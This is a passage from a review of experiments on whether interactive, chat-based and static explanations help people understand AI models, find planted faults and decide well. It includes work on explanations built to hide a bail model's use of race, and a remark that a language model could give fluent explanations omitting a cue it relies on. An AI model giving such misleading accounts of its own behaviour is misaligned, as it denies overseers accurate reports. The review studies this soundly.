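Cheng and colleagues (2019) tested explanations of a university admissions model, independently varying whether the explanations were interactive or static and whether they showed the model's inner workings. Varying these separately is useful because the role of sliders depends on whether users can see those workings. For example, a loan officer who can see the loan formula can calculate the outputs by hand, so sliders only save her some arithmetic. If she can't see the formula, sliders may be her only source of outputs. Liu,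 Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, summarise the study as finding that interactive explanations improved understanding of the model.

Hoque and Mueller (2021), in *Outcome-Explorer*, judged users' understanding by what they did with the controls. The tool draws a model as a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In one example, an area's property tax depends partly on how industrial the area is, and the tax affects house prices. If a user sets the tax by hand, changing the amount of industry no longer affects the tax, and the graph shows this by blurring the arrows that lead into it.

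Eighteen people without machine-learning expertise used both this graph and a screen with SHAP charts, with a different dataset for each and in a balanced order. In the housing task, they were given an ideal house that was too expensive and had to lower its price, for example from $35,000 to $25,000, with as few and as small changes to the inputs as possible. With the graph, they made an average of 3.00 changes to inputs that had no effect on the price, 47% fewer than the 5.68 they made with the SHAP charts (Cohen's d = 0.68, a medium-sized effect). But the total number of changes (10.21 and 12.74) and the time taken did not differ significantly, and trust in the system was no higher with the graph.

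This experiment compares two displays of a model rather than isolating the effect of interaction, because people could change the inputs on both screens. The measure also favours the graph somewhat, since a user could avoid changing useless inputs by staying away from blurred arrows. Participants with the SHAP charts kept changing these inputs even though the charts gave them an importance of zero. Some guessed that an input might start to matter later or have an indirect effect. The graph seems to have prevented such guesses, which is an advantage, though a printed graph might have done so equally well.

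#### A large test with decisions

Liu and colleagues instead tested whether interactive explanations help people make better decisions. In one task, participants predicted whether a criminal defendant would break the terms of release before trial. In another, they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the third, they read a short biography and picked the person's profession from five options. All the models were weighted sums, like the loan model. Each task had 1,296 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk and divided into six groups of 216.

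The researchers also wanted to know what happens when a model meets unfamiliar cases. They trained the two models of defendants only on people above their mid-twenties, then tested them on younger defendants as well. For the biographies, the model learned from longer texts and the test included shorter ones. They expected people to be better at catching the model's mistakes on such cases. These are the accuracies of people and models working separately:

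| Task | People, familiar cases | Model, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

Participants studied a few examples and then made 20 decisions, half of them about unfamiliar cases. The static explanation coloured the inputs that counted for or against a prediction. The interactive one also let people change a defendant's details, or delete words from a biography, and see how the prediction changed. Some groups saw explanations only while studying the examples, others also saw them while making decisions, and one group had no help.

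Interactive explanations did not make people significantly more accurate than static ones in any of the three tasks, on familiar or unfamiliar cases. In the two tasks about defendants, it made no significant difference whether people had an explanation at all. In the profession task, people did better when they had help during the decisions, but static help was as good as interactive help. (Since the help included the model's prediction, the benefit may have come from seeing the prediction and not from the explanation.)

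Interaction did not reduce overreliance either. In the task about release terms, the group with interactive explanations throughout agreed with the model's wrong predictions most often, though not significantly more often than the group with static explanations throughout. People in this task agreed less often with wrong predictions about unfamiliar defendants, as the researchers had hoped, but this was true whichever explanation they had. No group significantly outperformed the model alone.

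In this study, the interactive version displayed the model's numerical weights, while the static version hid them. Any benefit from the interactive version could therefore have come from the weights rather than the interaction. The lack of a benefit is more informative because the interactive version had this advantage. The study is also by far the largest in this section. Its designers chose the number of participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a small effect across the six groups, although a comparison between just two groups is less sensitive.

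These results are consistent with those of Cheng and colleagues, because the two experiments measured different things. A person can use the controls to learn exactly how the model treats younger defendants and still not know whether a given defendant will reoffend. Sliders only produce more outputs from the same model. As Chen and colleagues argued, these outputs add no outside information about the true answer.

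### Chat assistants

A chat assistant gives users more freedom than sliders because they can ask about anything. In the earlier trial, people did better with TalkToModel than with a dashboard. But a dashboard can also be interactive, so the difference may come from typing a question instead of finding the right control.

A later experiment suggests that the quality of the chat matters a great deal. Nguyen and colleagues kept TalkToModel's dataset, model and explanation methods and replaced only its conversation layer with one they call SimXAI. Thirty people recruited online used both versions, in random order, to answer questions about a model that predicts diabetes and about its data. Some questions were about the data, such as a feature's maximum value. Others were about the model, such as its prediction for a certain patient, the feature that mattered most, or what it would predict if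 one value changed.

Participants gave 227 correct answers with the new version, SimXAI, and 138 with the old one, TalkToModel. Average accuracy was 84.1% with SimXAI and 53.3% with TalkToModel, counting "unable to answer" as wrong. Participants also spent less time chatting with SimXAI, an average of 5.8 minutes compared with 7.4. Both versions used the same underlying explanations, so the difference must come from how well each version turned questions into operations and operations into replies.

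One of the researchers' examples shows how this happens. A user asks what the model would predict if the patient's glucose were 50, and both versions correctly report that diabetes is unlikely. The user then asks, "What if it was 105?" SimXAI sets the glucose to 105 and again reports that diabetes is unlikely. TalkToModel takes "it" to be the body mass index, sets that to 105 while keeping the glucose at 50, and reports that diabetes is likely. A user who doesn't read the reply closely would wrongly conclude that a glucose level of 105 makes the model predict diabetes.

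Participants could use the chat while they answered, so the experiment measures how well people can look things up, not whether they could predict the model afterwards without the chat. It also had no group with fixed explanations, so it can't show whether even a well-designed chat does better than a good printed page.

#### Chat against written answers

Kruschel and colleagues tested what people had learned once they could no longer use the chat. They recruited 42 people with at least a year of experience in decision-making roles and gave them a model that predicts hourly bike rentals from the weather, the time and the type of day. The model is related to the additive models that Gamut displays, so charts can show how much each input adds to a prediction.

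The researchers deliberately made the model worse by training it on only part of the data. This raised its average error from about 80 bikes to about 130 and produced some implausible patterns, such as higher demand in strong winds. People without special expertise could question such patterns using common sense, so they had a fair chance of outperforming the model.

All participants had the same charts and saw the model's predictions. Half could also ask questions of a chat assistant that was based on an OpenAI language model and had access to the bike model. The other half had a panel of written questions and answers, based on common pretest questions and the topics the assistant was supposed to cover. The two groups therefore had similar information, but only the assistant could answer questions about a particular case.

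In the first phase, participants predicted rentals for 16 cases and received feedback. The model was accurate on eight of these cases and poor on the other eight. In the second phase, they made predictions for new cases without the feedback, the chat or the written answers, and then took two tests of eight questions each. One test asked how the model behaves. The other asked where its errors are largest. These are the results:

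| Measure | Chat assistant | Written answers | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the model's behaviour answered correctly | 50% | 47% | 20% by guessing |
| Questions about where the model errs answered correctly | 34% | 31% | 17% by guessing |
| Average error of people's own predictions, in bikes | 100.73 | 97.87 | 120.56 for the model |

None of the differences between the two groups is significant. Participants as a whole made significantly smaller errors than the model, but the experiment can't show whether either kind of help contributed to this, because every participant had help. They may have learned from the feedback or the charts, or they may already have known when people like to cycle.

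Kruschel and colleagues call these results preliminary, but they argue that a much larger sample would probably not change them because the observed differences are so small. This seems too confident. The reported figures for the first test imply a 95% confidence interval from about 9 percentage points worse with chat to about 15 points better, and a gain of 15 points is more than one extra correct answer out of eight. The experiment doesn't support the idea that chat helps people learn about a model, but with about 20 people in each group, it can't rule out a useful benefit.

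Participants used the help less than the researchers hoped, even though they spent an average of 74 minutes on the study. They may have had little left to ask after seeing the charts. An assistant might add more when the model is a neural network, which no set of charts can show in full. The researchers plan to include such a model in their full study.

A chat assistant might also make people rely on a model too much. He et al. (2025) compared a chat assistant with a dashboard. According to Kruschel et al., the results suggest that chat makes users more satisfied and helps them find information faster. They also cite the experiment as evidence that both kinds of interface can lead to overreliance, and warn that a language model's fluent replies may increase users' feeling of understanding more than their actual understanding.

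### A chat assistant that corrects its users

The assistants described so far answer whatever the user asks. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) tested one that also points out when the explanation on the screen doesn't support a conclusion the user is drawing.

This can happen with the loan model. Suppose an interface draws a line chart of how Applicant B's score would change with each input. The line for missed payments is steeper than the line for income, so a user might conclude that missed payments contributed more to his refusal. But in the earlier comparison with the average applicant, his low income counted for more. The slope shows how the score would change if the input changed, not how much the input contributed to the current score.

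People can make a similar mistake with feature attributions. Applicant A's missed payments contribute −3, so someone might infer that the value is too low and should be higher, but more missed payments would make things worse for her. One participant in Xuan and colleagues' interviews reasoned this way about a credit model, concluding that three features had low values and needed to go up because their contributions were negative.

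All nine interviewees tried to read a feature's importance off line charts of this kind. The researchers call such explanations "leaky" because people need to know details that the explanations leave out to read them correctly. People who don't know those details make plausible assumptions instead.

For the main experiment, Xuan and colleagues recruited people online and kept 316 valid responses. The model scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Each participant saw one type of explanation, either a feature attribution or a set of line charts, in one of three conditions. The first group had the explanation and a brief note about what it shows. The second group also had an assistant that warned them when the explanation couldn't answer their question and told them why. The third group's assistant gave the same warnings and then provided another explanation that did answer the question.

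People with an assistant had to ask it at least five questions about each of two applicants. Then everyone took a test on two new applicants without any assistant. The explanation contained the answer to four of the ten questions. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table gives the share of these six that people got right:

| | Explanation only | With warnings | With warnings and a second explanation |
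|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Line charts | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

All the differences within each row are significant, and they are far larger than the effects in most of the other experiments in this section. The group with a second explanation also did about 13 points better on the four questions that had an answer, for both types of explanation. The assistant had often warned people, since more than three quarters of their questions went beyond what the explanation could answer. If the warnings had only taught them to choose "cannot tell" more often, they should have done worse on those four questions.

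The experiment still doesn't show that interaction was responsible. People with an assistant received corrections that the first group never saw, and the third group also received further explanations. They also spent longer on the study, about 16 minutes on average compared with 10. A fixed page could carry the same corrections, for example a line under each chart that reads "a steeper line does not mean that this input mattered more for this applicant". Xuan and colleagues think that a full list of such limits would overload people, so it is better to mention a limit when a user runs into it. This is plausible, but they didn't test it against a page with a few well-chosen warnings.

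The test also measures whether people understand the explanation, which isn't the same as understanding the model. Someone who correctly answers "cannot tell" has avoided a false belief about the model but hasn't necessarily gained a true one. Avoiding false beliefs is still valuable, especially when one could lead someone to advise an applicant to miss more payments.

### The same data with and without filters

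Hossain and colleagues made the most direct attempt to keep the information the same in both conditions. Their tool, ExCritique, is for researchers who need to check thousands of explanations that a model writes about its own answers. The model receives a picture, answers a multiple-choice question about it and explains the answer. Automated measures then score the explanation, for instance by how many of its claims the picture supports.

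The scores can be misleading too. In one example, the model's explanation describes a cow and a sheep as having a symbiotic relationship, when the correct answer is that they compete. A measure of whether the explanation mentions the relevant things in the picture still gives it full marks, because it mentions both animals.

Sixteen people with experience of machine learning, most of them PhD students, used both ExCritique and a plainer, spreadsheet-like screen. Both tools showed the pictures, answers, explanations, scores and supporting details, along with charts of the score distributions. The plainer screen let people sort the examples and open them one by one. ExCritique also let them filter examples by selecting a range on a chart, combine several filters, and explore a map that placed similar examples close together. Participants had ten minutes with each tool to find as many faulty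 explanations or doubtful scores as they could. They used a different dataset each time, and the researchers balanced the order.

With ExCritique, participants reported problems in an average of 2.44 examples, compared with 1.69 on the plainer screen. The difference is only just significant (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 1.47). Participants opened about as many examples with both (6.25 and 5.56, not a significant difference), so the filters seem to have led them to more suspicious ones. One participant said that finding examples with a high score on one measure and a low score on another took two clicks in ExCritique and a lot of scrolling on the plainer screen.

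The reported problems are the participants' own judgements, and nobody checked whether they were right. A tool that made people more suspicious but no more accurate would produce the same result. ExCritique also had five ready-made filters for particular combinations of scores, such as explanations that are rich in relevant concepts but not supported by the picture. The instructions encouraged participants to look for disagreements between scores, so these filters gave them a place to start. ExCritique therefore offered more guidance than the tool it was compared with, although both provided the same information.

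The advantage may grow as people get used to the tool, as Hossain's team expects, but the study had only one short session with each interface. Participants did not rate ExCritique significantly higher for efficiency, and its average usability score was slightly lower than the plainer screen's (69.7 versus 72.5 out of 100).

### Testing beliefs, spending time and looking for confirmation

The usual argument for interaction is that it lets people test their beliefs about the model. A loan officer who thinks that one fewer missed payment always leads to approval can try this on Applicant B and see that it doesn't. If this is how interaction helps, it should help most on tests of how well users understand the model's behaviour, and less on tests of whether they can tell if the model is right. The results of Cheng and colleagues and Liu and colleagues fit this pattern. This account could also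 explain why chat made no measurable difference in the bike study, where the charts already showed how the model worked.

However, interactive explanations require people to use the controls, and many don't. Before their main experiment, Liu and colleagues watched 15 students use the interactive explanations. Some touched the controls only when asked, while others played with them for so long that the sessions overran. One student said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." Another tried the controls on the first few examples and then felt no need to continue. The researchers added a video and a counter that reminded people to use the controls, but the interactive explanations still did not improve accuracy in the main experiment.

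The most obvious drawback of interactive explanations is that they take longer to use. In the main experiment, people with interactive explanations took 12 minutes and the rest took 7. The gap between interactive and static explanations is probably smaller, because "the rest" includes the group that had no help and fewer examples to study. Liu and colleagues set no time limit, so lack of time can't explain why the interactive groups didn't do better. A bank would still have to pay its officers for the extra minutes, and in this case the only benefit would be that they found the tool more useful.

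Extra time can also make interaction look more effective than it is. In the experiment with the correcting assistant, people who chatted spent six or seven minutes longer thinking about the explanation than people who didn't. For a fair comparison, the others needed the same amount of time, with more examples to study. ExCritique's trial avoided this problem because everyone had ten minutes with each tool.

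Third, people may use the controls to look for confirmation. An officer might believe that the loan model refuses everyone with two or more missed payments. She takes Applicant A, whose income is 4, and tries one, two and three missed payments. The model approves the first version and refuses the other two, as she expected. In the table at the start of this section, she has read part of the column for an income of 4. She never reaches the next column, where the model approves someone with two missed payments. The printed table would have shown that exception beside the cases she tried.

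Xuan and colleagues saw something similar in their interviews. After participants had interpreted three explanations one at a time, they received all three together on a dashboard, which contained the answers to all the questions they had got wrong. Many kept relying on the explanation they liked best and used the others to support what they already thought. One participant had wrongly inferred feature importance from the line charts. Because the attribution seemed consistent with this reading, the participant took it as proof that the charts could be read that way. Another couldn't make sense of the attribution and ignored it. A chat assistant that supplied the right explanation without any warning didn't reliably correct such mistakes either.

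Liu and colleagues have weaker evidence of the same kind. After the tasks about defendants, they asked people which three features had most influenced their decisions. Those who had used interactive explanations were more likely to name age and the type of offence in one task, and race and sex in the other. The researchers suggest that interaction may have reinforced existing biases. But these are self-reports, and race is one of the three features most closely related to reoffending in that dataset. A menu for changing a defendant's race might also have drawn people's attention to it.

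Users' tendency to seek confirmation of what they already believe is probably the best explanation for why more information so often fails to correct a mistake, but the evidence for it comes mainly from nine interviews. To test it properly, researchers would have to ask people what they believe about a model, record every change they make, and count how many of those changes could have proved them wrong. If most of the changes could not have done so, a designer could have the interface suggest a case that might challenge the user's belief. For example, after the officer's third attempt with an income of 4, it could offer her an applicant with two missed payments and an income of 5, and ask her to guess the output before seeing it.

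## Tests in which users must find a model's faults

Researchers can test whether explanations expose a model's faults by planting a fault in it. They might train the model on wrong labels, give it a misleading cue such as snow in every photo of a wolf, or let it use a protected attribute such as race. They then show people the model's outputs and explanations and ask whether the model is fit for use. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a literature review for a US defence research programme, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) wrote that bug-finding tasks "hold promise" for evaluating explanations because they get users to explore the system.

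### A fault in the loan model

Suppose that branch 7 of the bank used to lend only to customers it knew well, nearly all of whom repaid. A model trained on the bank's records might learn to treat the branch itself as a sign of safety:

score = 2 × income − 3 × missed payments + 5 (if the application comes from branch 7)

Applicant A now scores 7 at branch 7 and gets her loan, but she still scores 2 at any other branch and is refused. The bank won't notice this fault if it tests the model on past loans from the same records, because branch 7's customers did repay. The fault starts to matter when branch 7 begins to accept applications from strangers.

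Finding this fault is harder than predicting the model's outputs, because a loan officer would have to know how branch 7 used to choose its customers, which no explanation of the model can show. Finding the fault is also more useful in practice, because a bank can run the model whenever it wants an output, but someone has to decide whether to use the model at all.

Whether the officer finds the fault also depends on which applicants she looks at. If Applicant A applies at another branch, and the officer compares her with the average applicant at that branch, the attribution is −2 for income, −3 for missed payments and 0 for the branch. This attribution is accurate and looks reasonable. Only an applicant from branch 7 would have a bar of +5 for the branch. An officer who had heard rumours about branches would check such an applicant at once, while another might check dozens of applicants from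 other branches and find nothing. An experiment that tells participants what to look for therefore sets a much easier task than the one an auditor usually faces.

A good experiment also includes a model without faults, because someone who rejects every model will seem to catch every fault. It needs a group that sees no explanations, since people may spot the fault from the outputs alone.

### Choosing the better of two models

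The best-known early success is in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME. It used a fault already present in a collection of internet newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism. The posts contain headers and authors' names, which help a model guess the topic in this collection but not elsewhere. The researchers trained one model on the original posts and another on a version with many of these clues removed.

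| | Trained on original posts | Trained on cleaned posts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on other posts from the collection | 94.0% | 88.6% |
| Accuracy on web pages about religion | 57.3% | 69.0% |

Anyone who relied on the first row would choose the wrong model. Workers on Mechanical Turk instead saw both models' explanations of six posts side by side, with up to six words per explanation, and chose the model they thought would do better in the real world. Each of the four versions of the screen was tested with 100 people. The explanations came from either LIME or a simpler method that removes words until the output changes. The software picked the posts either at random or so that their explanations covered many important words with little repetition. Most people chose the better model with all four versions, and they did so most often with LIME and the deliberately chosen posts.

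Another group of workers improved the worse model by marking words it should ignore. After three rounds of about 3.6 minutes each, the retrained models were much more accurate on the web pages, although the workers had no expertise in machine learning and didn't know these pages existed.

These results are encouraging, but the tasks gave people a lot of help. In the first, they knew that one of the two models was better, so guessing would succeed half the time. In the second, the request to remove words implied that some words were bad. People also needed no special knowledge to see that a fragment of an email header is irrelevant to religion. Neither task had a group that worked without explanations.

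For a third test, Ribeiro and colleagues planted a fault. They trained a model on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and it learned to label animals by the snow. Then they showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow that it called a wolf and a wolf without snow that it called a husky. The students said whether they trusted the model and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered again after seeing explanations of the same ten predictions:

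| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but no comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations. The researchers chose students who had all taken a graduate course in machine learning, because the task requires some familiarity with misleading correlations. Almost half thought of the snow before they saw any explanation. The two mistakes probably helped, since each broke the pattern in a different direction.

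### Judging one model at a time

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people, most with some experience of machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company that sells models for recognising animals. Participants saw pictures of dogs, each with the breed that a model had predicted and a map of the pixels that counted towards the prediction. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

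The researchers used a sound model and four faulty set-ups. They trained one model on random labels and reset the last layer of another to random numbers. They gave a sound model pictures of dog breeds that were not in its training data. Finally, they trained a model on pictures in which each breed had its own background, such as snow for Great Pyrenees and a canyon for beagles.

Participants firmly rejected the first three, but mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. They rarely gave the maps as their reason. The model that relied on backgrounds was a better test of the maps, because the test pictures had the same backgrounds as the training pictures, so it could still name the breeds correctly. These are the average ratings with three methods for making the maps:

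| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound model | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Model that relied on backgrounds | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people failed to identify defective models using the maps. For the backgrounds, this seems too harsh on the first two methods. Participants using those methods rated the faulty model well below the sound one, and most said that the map had not highlighted the part of the picture they expected. But with integrated gradients, they rated the faulty model slightly above the sound one.

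Even the lower ratings are hard to interpret, because everyone saw maps. The pictures were strange (the background for Chihuahuas was blue sky), so a careful tester might have become suspicious even without a map. The researchers also point out that people may have relied on the predicted breeds because dogs are familiar. A tester who can't tell whether an X-ray prediction is right would have to rely on something other than the predictions.

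In a separate computer test, the researchers trained a model on pictures in which every bird was in front of a sky and every dog was in front of a bamboo forest. They confirmed that the model could tell sky from bamboo 97% of the time with no animal in the picture. The attribution maps did put weight on the backgrounds, so they contained evidence of this kind of fault, but people had to notice it and decide that it mattered.

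Wrong labels gave the opposite result. When the researchers flipped 10% of the labels in the training data, the map for a mislabelled picture looked much the same as the map from a model that had learned the right label. A user would be unlikely to find the mistake from such a map, however long she studied it.

### When users don't know what to look for

The second study by Adebayo's team, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), separated people who knew about the possible cues from people who didn't. It begins with the example of an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that the model relies on a tag that a hospital puts on its images, and the question is whether she can find this out from explanations.

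The researchers used three cues: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. To check that a model really relied on a cue, they took images without it that the model had not assigned to the class linked with the cue. They then added the cue and counted how many of the images moved into that class:

spurious score = images that move into the linked class / images tested

If pasting a tag on 100 X-rays changes the model's prediction to the linked class for 90 of them, the score is 0.9. The researchers called a model faulty if it scored above 0.85 for any cue, and sound if it scored below 0.1 for every cue.

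They then recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated models that classify dogs on the same five-point scale as in the earlier study. The researchers told one group about the possible cues and left the other group in the dark. Each participant had one of three kinds of explanation or only the model's predictions. SmoothGrad highlights pixels. *TCAV* takes a concept that the user has defined with example images, such as "hospital tag", and scores how sensitive an output is to it. *Influence functions* list the training images that most affected a prediction. These are the median ratings:

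| | Sound model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No explanation brought the faulty model's rating below the middle of the scale among people who didn't know about the cues. Among those warned about them, only TCAV did. The warning did not help people who saw no explanations, and they rated the faulty model higher than the sound one.

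The explanations still lowered ratings of the faulty model. People who didn't know about the cues gave it a 4 without explanations and a 3 with any type of explanation, and the paper marks these results as statistically significant. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the faulty model also scored a point lower than the sound one. Influence functions seem only to have made people more cautious, since people who saw them gave both models a 3. A bank might investigate a model because its testers rated it 3 instead of 4, but a tester who is merely unsure hasn't found the fault and couldn't tell the developers what to fix.

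#### What the explanations contained

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the attribution maps by computer, using a measure of visual similarity on which two random images score almost 0 and identical images score 1. When a faulty model received an image with the tag, its map was fairly similar (0.47 to 0.88, depending on the method and the images) to an ideal map that highlights only the tag. For blurred backgrounds the similarity was only 0.13 to 0.35. So the maps can show when a model relies on a visible object but are poor at showing when it relies on a blur.

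An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without one. The researchers compared the maps that faulty and sound models produced for such images, and concluded that the maps would not reveal the fault. Their figures don't clearly support this, because for three of the four methods the similarity between the two models' maps was 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak by their own rule of thumb. But in practice the engineer has only one model, and no map from a sound version to compare with it.

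The maps also gave false alarms. When a sound model received an image with the tag, its map often highlighted the tag even though the model wasn't relying on it. These maps had a similarity of 0.41 to 0.81 to the ideal map of a faulty model. A tester who had heard about the tag could easily see it highlighted and reject a sound model. TCAV was less prone to false alarms, but it couldn't detect the blur even when the researchers tested for it.

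*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful. Its subtitle reverses the earlier paper's title, suggesting that some explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown cues. The paper proposes a way to compare how well different types of explanation detect a cue when the user doesn't know what the cue is. This could identify methods whose output contains the necessary information. However, the bird and dog studies showed that an explanation can contain this information without leading people to reject the model.

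### Explanations that are themselves wrong

An explanation can hide a fault even when it matches every model output that anyone has checked.

Suppose that another bank's model refuses everyone born abroad. The bank has records of 100 applicants. The 30 who were born abroad have all lived at their current address for less than three years, and the other 70 have all lived at theirs for at least three years. The rule "refuse anyone with less than three years at the same address" then agrees with the model in all 100 cases, so its fidelity is 100%. The rule sounds harmless, but it is false, because the model would still refuse someone born abroad who has lived in the same house for ten years.

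In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove that misleading explanations can exist and show how to produce them. They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender. They also modified a program that summarises models as lists of rules. The modified program left out race and gender and favoured inputs that people expect to see, such as previous time in jail and failures to appear in court. The rules still had to match the model's outputs closely, which was possible because other inputs are related to race and gender.

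The bail model was a readable list of rules, so it was possible to check whether people objected to it. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model when they saw the misleading explanation than when they saw the model's own rules. If this is a ratio of two percentages, at most about 10% could have trusted the model after reading its real rules. The experts knew what was wrong with using race, but they trusted the model because the explanation hid its use of race.

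The experts needed access to the model, and reading the explanation more carefully would not have helped them. In a dashboard that runs the real model, an expert could change a defendant's race, leave everything else the same and see whether the output changed. This test would not work if the dashboard ran the misleading rules in place of the model, because the rules have no input for race.

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, tested a cruder kind of wrong explanation. They recruited 327 people online and kept 286 valid responses. Participants first labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not. They then labelled the same tweets again with a model's help, though the researchers told them only that the tweets were "very similar". The models were right about 97%, 76% or 3% of tweets. Some participants saw four highlighted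 words that had influenced the model, some saw four random words and some saw no highlights. These are the average trust scores from a questionnaire:

| Model's accuracy | Influential words | Random words | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The model's accuracy affected trust more than the explanations did. When the model was nearly always right, highlighting words lowered trust by the same amount whether the words were influential or random. Random highlights produced lower trust than influential ones only with the model that was 76% accurate, which made three or four visible mistakes in 15 tweets. Perhaps people look harder at an explanation once the outputs have made them suspicious. If so, a planted cue would be harder to find, because a model that relies on one can look accurate until the cue stops predicting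 the right answer.

(The random words were not completely uninformative. Given only those four words, the accurate model gave the same label as for the whole tweet 74% of the time, compared with 98% for the influential words and 50% by chance.)

Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that faithful explanations can't mislead people into trusting a bad model. But their bad model was wrong about 97% of tweets, which is easy to notice for participants who have just labelled the same tweets themselves. Participants also seem to have confused being wrong with being unpredictable. They rated this model as less predictable than the most accurate one, although it always gives the opposite answer to that model and is just as easy to predict.

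The researchers also counted how often people gave up a correct label because the model disagreed. With the most accurate model, this happened in 36% of possible cases when people saw influential words highlighted and in 6% when they saw no highlights. So the people who reported less trust followed the model's mistakes more often. This result is worrying, but the evidence is weak because the model made only about one mistake per participant and each group had only about 32 people. The percentages therefore correspond to roughly eleven people and two people. The researchers call this measure ambiguous.

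### Does it help to suspect the fault already?

One reply to the disappointing results is that explanations work for users who already suspect a particular fault. Adebayo's team partly agrees, concluding in a 2022 paper that explanations can reveal a model's reliance on a visible cue if the user already knows about the cue. The team advises such users to examine images that contain the cue.

Their experiment with people supports this for only one of the three methods. Knowing about the cues lowered the faulty model's rating from 3 to 2 with TCAV but left it at 3 with SmoothGrad and influence functions. TCAV may have done better because it gives a score for the cue the user suspects. With SmoothGrad's map or the list of training images from influence functions, the user has to decide how much highlighting, or how many similar images, would be too much.

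The wolf experiment fits the reply quite well, since the students knew about misleading correlations and many had already thought of the snow. The newsgroup experiment fits it less well, because the workers had no reason to suspect email headers but could recognise an irrelevant word when they saw one. A fault may be easier to find when the explanation puts it into words than when it highlights part of an image, but these experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

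A user who suspects a particular fault can often test for it without any explanation. The officer who wonders about branch 7 can change the branch on Applicant A's application and see the score fall from 7 to 2. Adebayo's team used the same method to establish that their models were faulty, and it worked even for the blurred background, which the maps and TCAV couldn't reliably detect. A what-if dashboard makes such tests easy for tables of data, but for images someone has to be able to add or remove the cue. Explanations would be most valuable for faults that nobody has thought of, but these experiments found the least benefit for those faults.

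Planted faults may also differ from those people meet at work. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that current tests might not carry over to real situations, and proposes a shared collection of misleading datasets and faulty models. A planted cue is usually very strong, like the tag that changes at least 85% of outputs. A real model might rely on a cue only slightly, or only for some patients, which would be harder to see. However, real developers have weeks instead of minutes to find faults, and their users tell them about mistakes.

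All these experiments with people used classifiers and date from 2016 to 2022. The bike-rental study and the trial of ExCritique are both from 2026, but neither asked people to find a cue that researchers had planted in a language model. That could be even harder, because a language model that relies on such a cue can write a fluent explanation that omits it, just as the rules for the bail model omitted race.

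## Decision-making experiments and what they show when pooled

A loan officer who knows of no fault in the model still has to decide, for each application, whether to accept its recommendation. Many experiments test this kind of decision by scoring people's final answers against the truth, such as whether a borrower repaid. Researchers now have enough of these experiments to combine the results statistically.

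### Three groups and one useful comparison

The usual design compares a group that decides alone, a group that also sees the model's recommendation, and a group that sees the recommendation with an explanation. Alufaisan and Marusich (2020) used this design in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* for two tasks, predicting people's incomes and predicting whether defendants would reoffend. People tended to decide more accurately when they saw the model's prediction, but there was no conclusive evidence that adding an explanation made a meaningful difference. Participants could tell to some extent when the model was wrong, and explanations did not significantly change this.

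Suppose loan officers judge 65% of applications correctly when working alone, 74% when they see a model's recommendations, and 75% when they also see explanations. The recommendations added nine points and the explanations one, yet a software company could truthfully say that officers with its "explainable AI" did 10 points better than officers without it. A study can measure the effect of explanations only by comparing officers who see both with officers who see only recommendations, with everything else on their screens the same, including any confidence score.

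### How accuracy can rise while judgement gets worse

Decision accuracy is only indirect evidence that people understand a model, because they can score well by following a good model without understanding it. Someone who accepts every recommendation from a model that is right 80% of the time will also be right 80% of the time.

Explanations can therefore raise accuracy just by making people more compliant. Here is a made-up example with 100 applications:

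| | Recommendation only | Recommendation and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations she accepts | 64 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations she accepts | 10 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 64 + 10 = 74 | 72 + 6 = 78 |

With the explanations, she makes four more correct decisions, even though she has become worse at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones. Her overreliance, the share of wrong recommendations she accepts, has risen from 50% to 70%. She used to accept correct recommendations 30 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and now the gap is 20 points.

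Whether this kind of change helps depends on the model. With two possible answers,

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − o)

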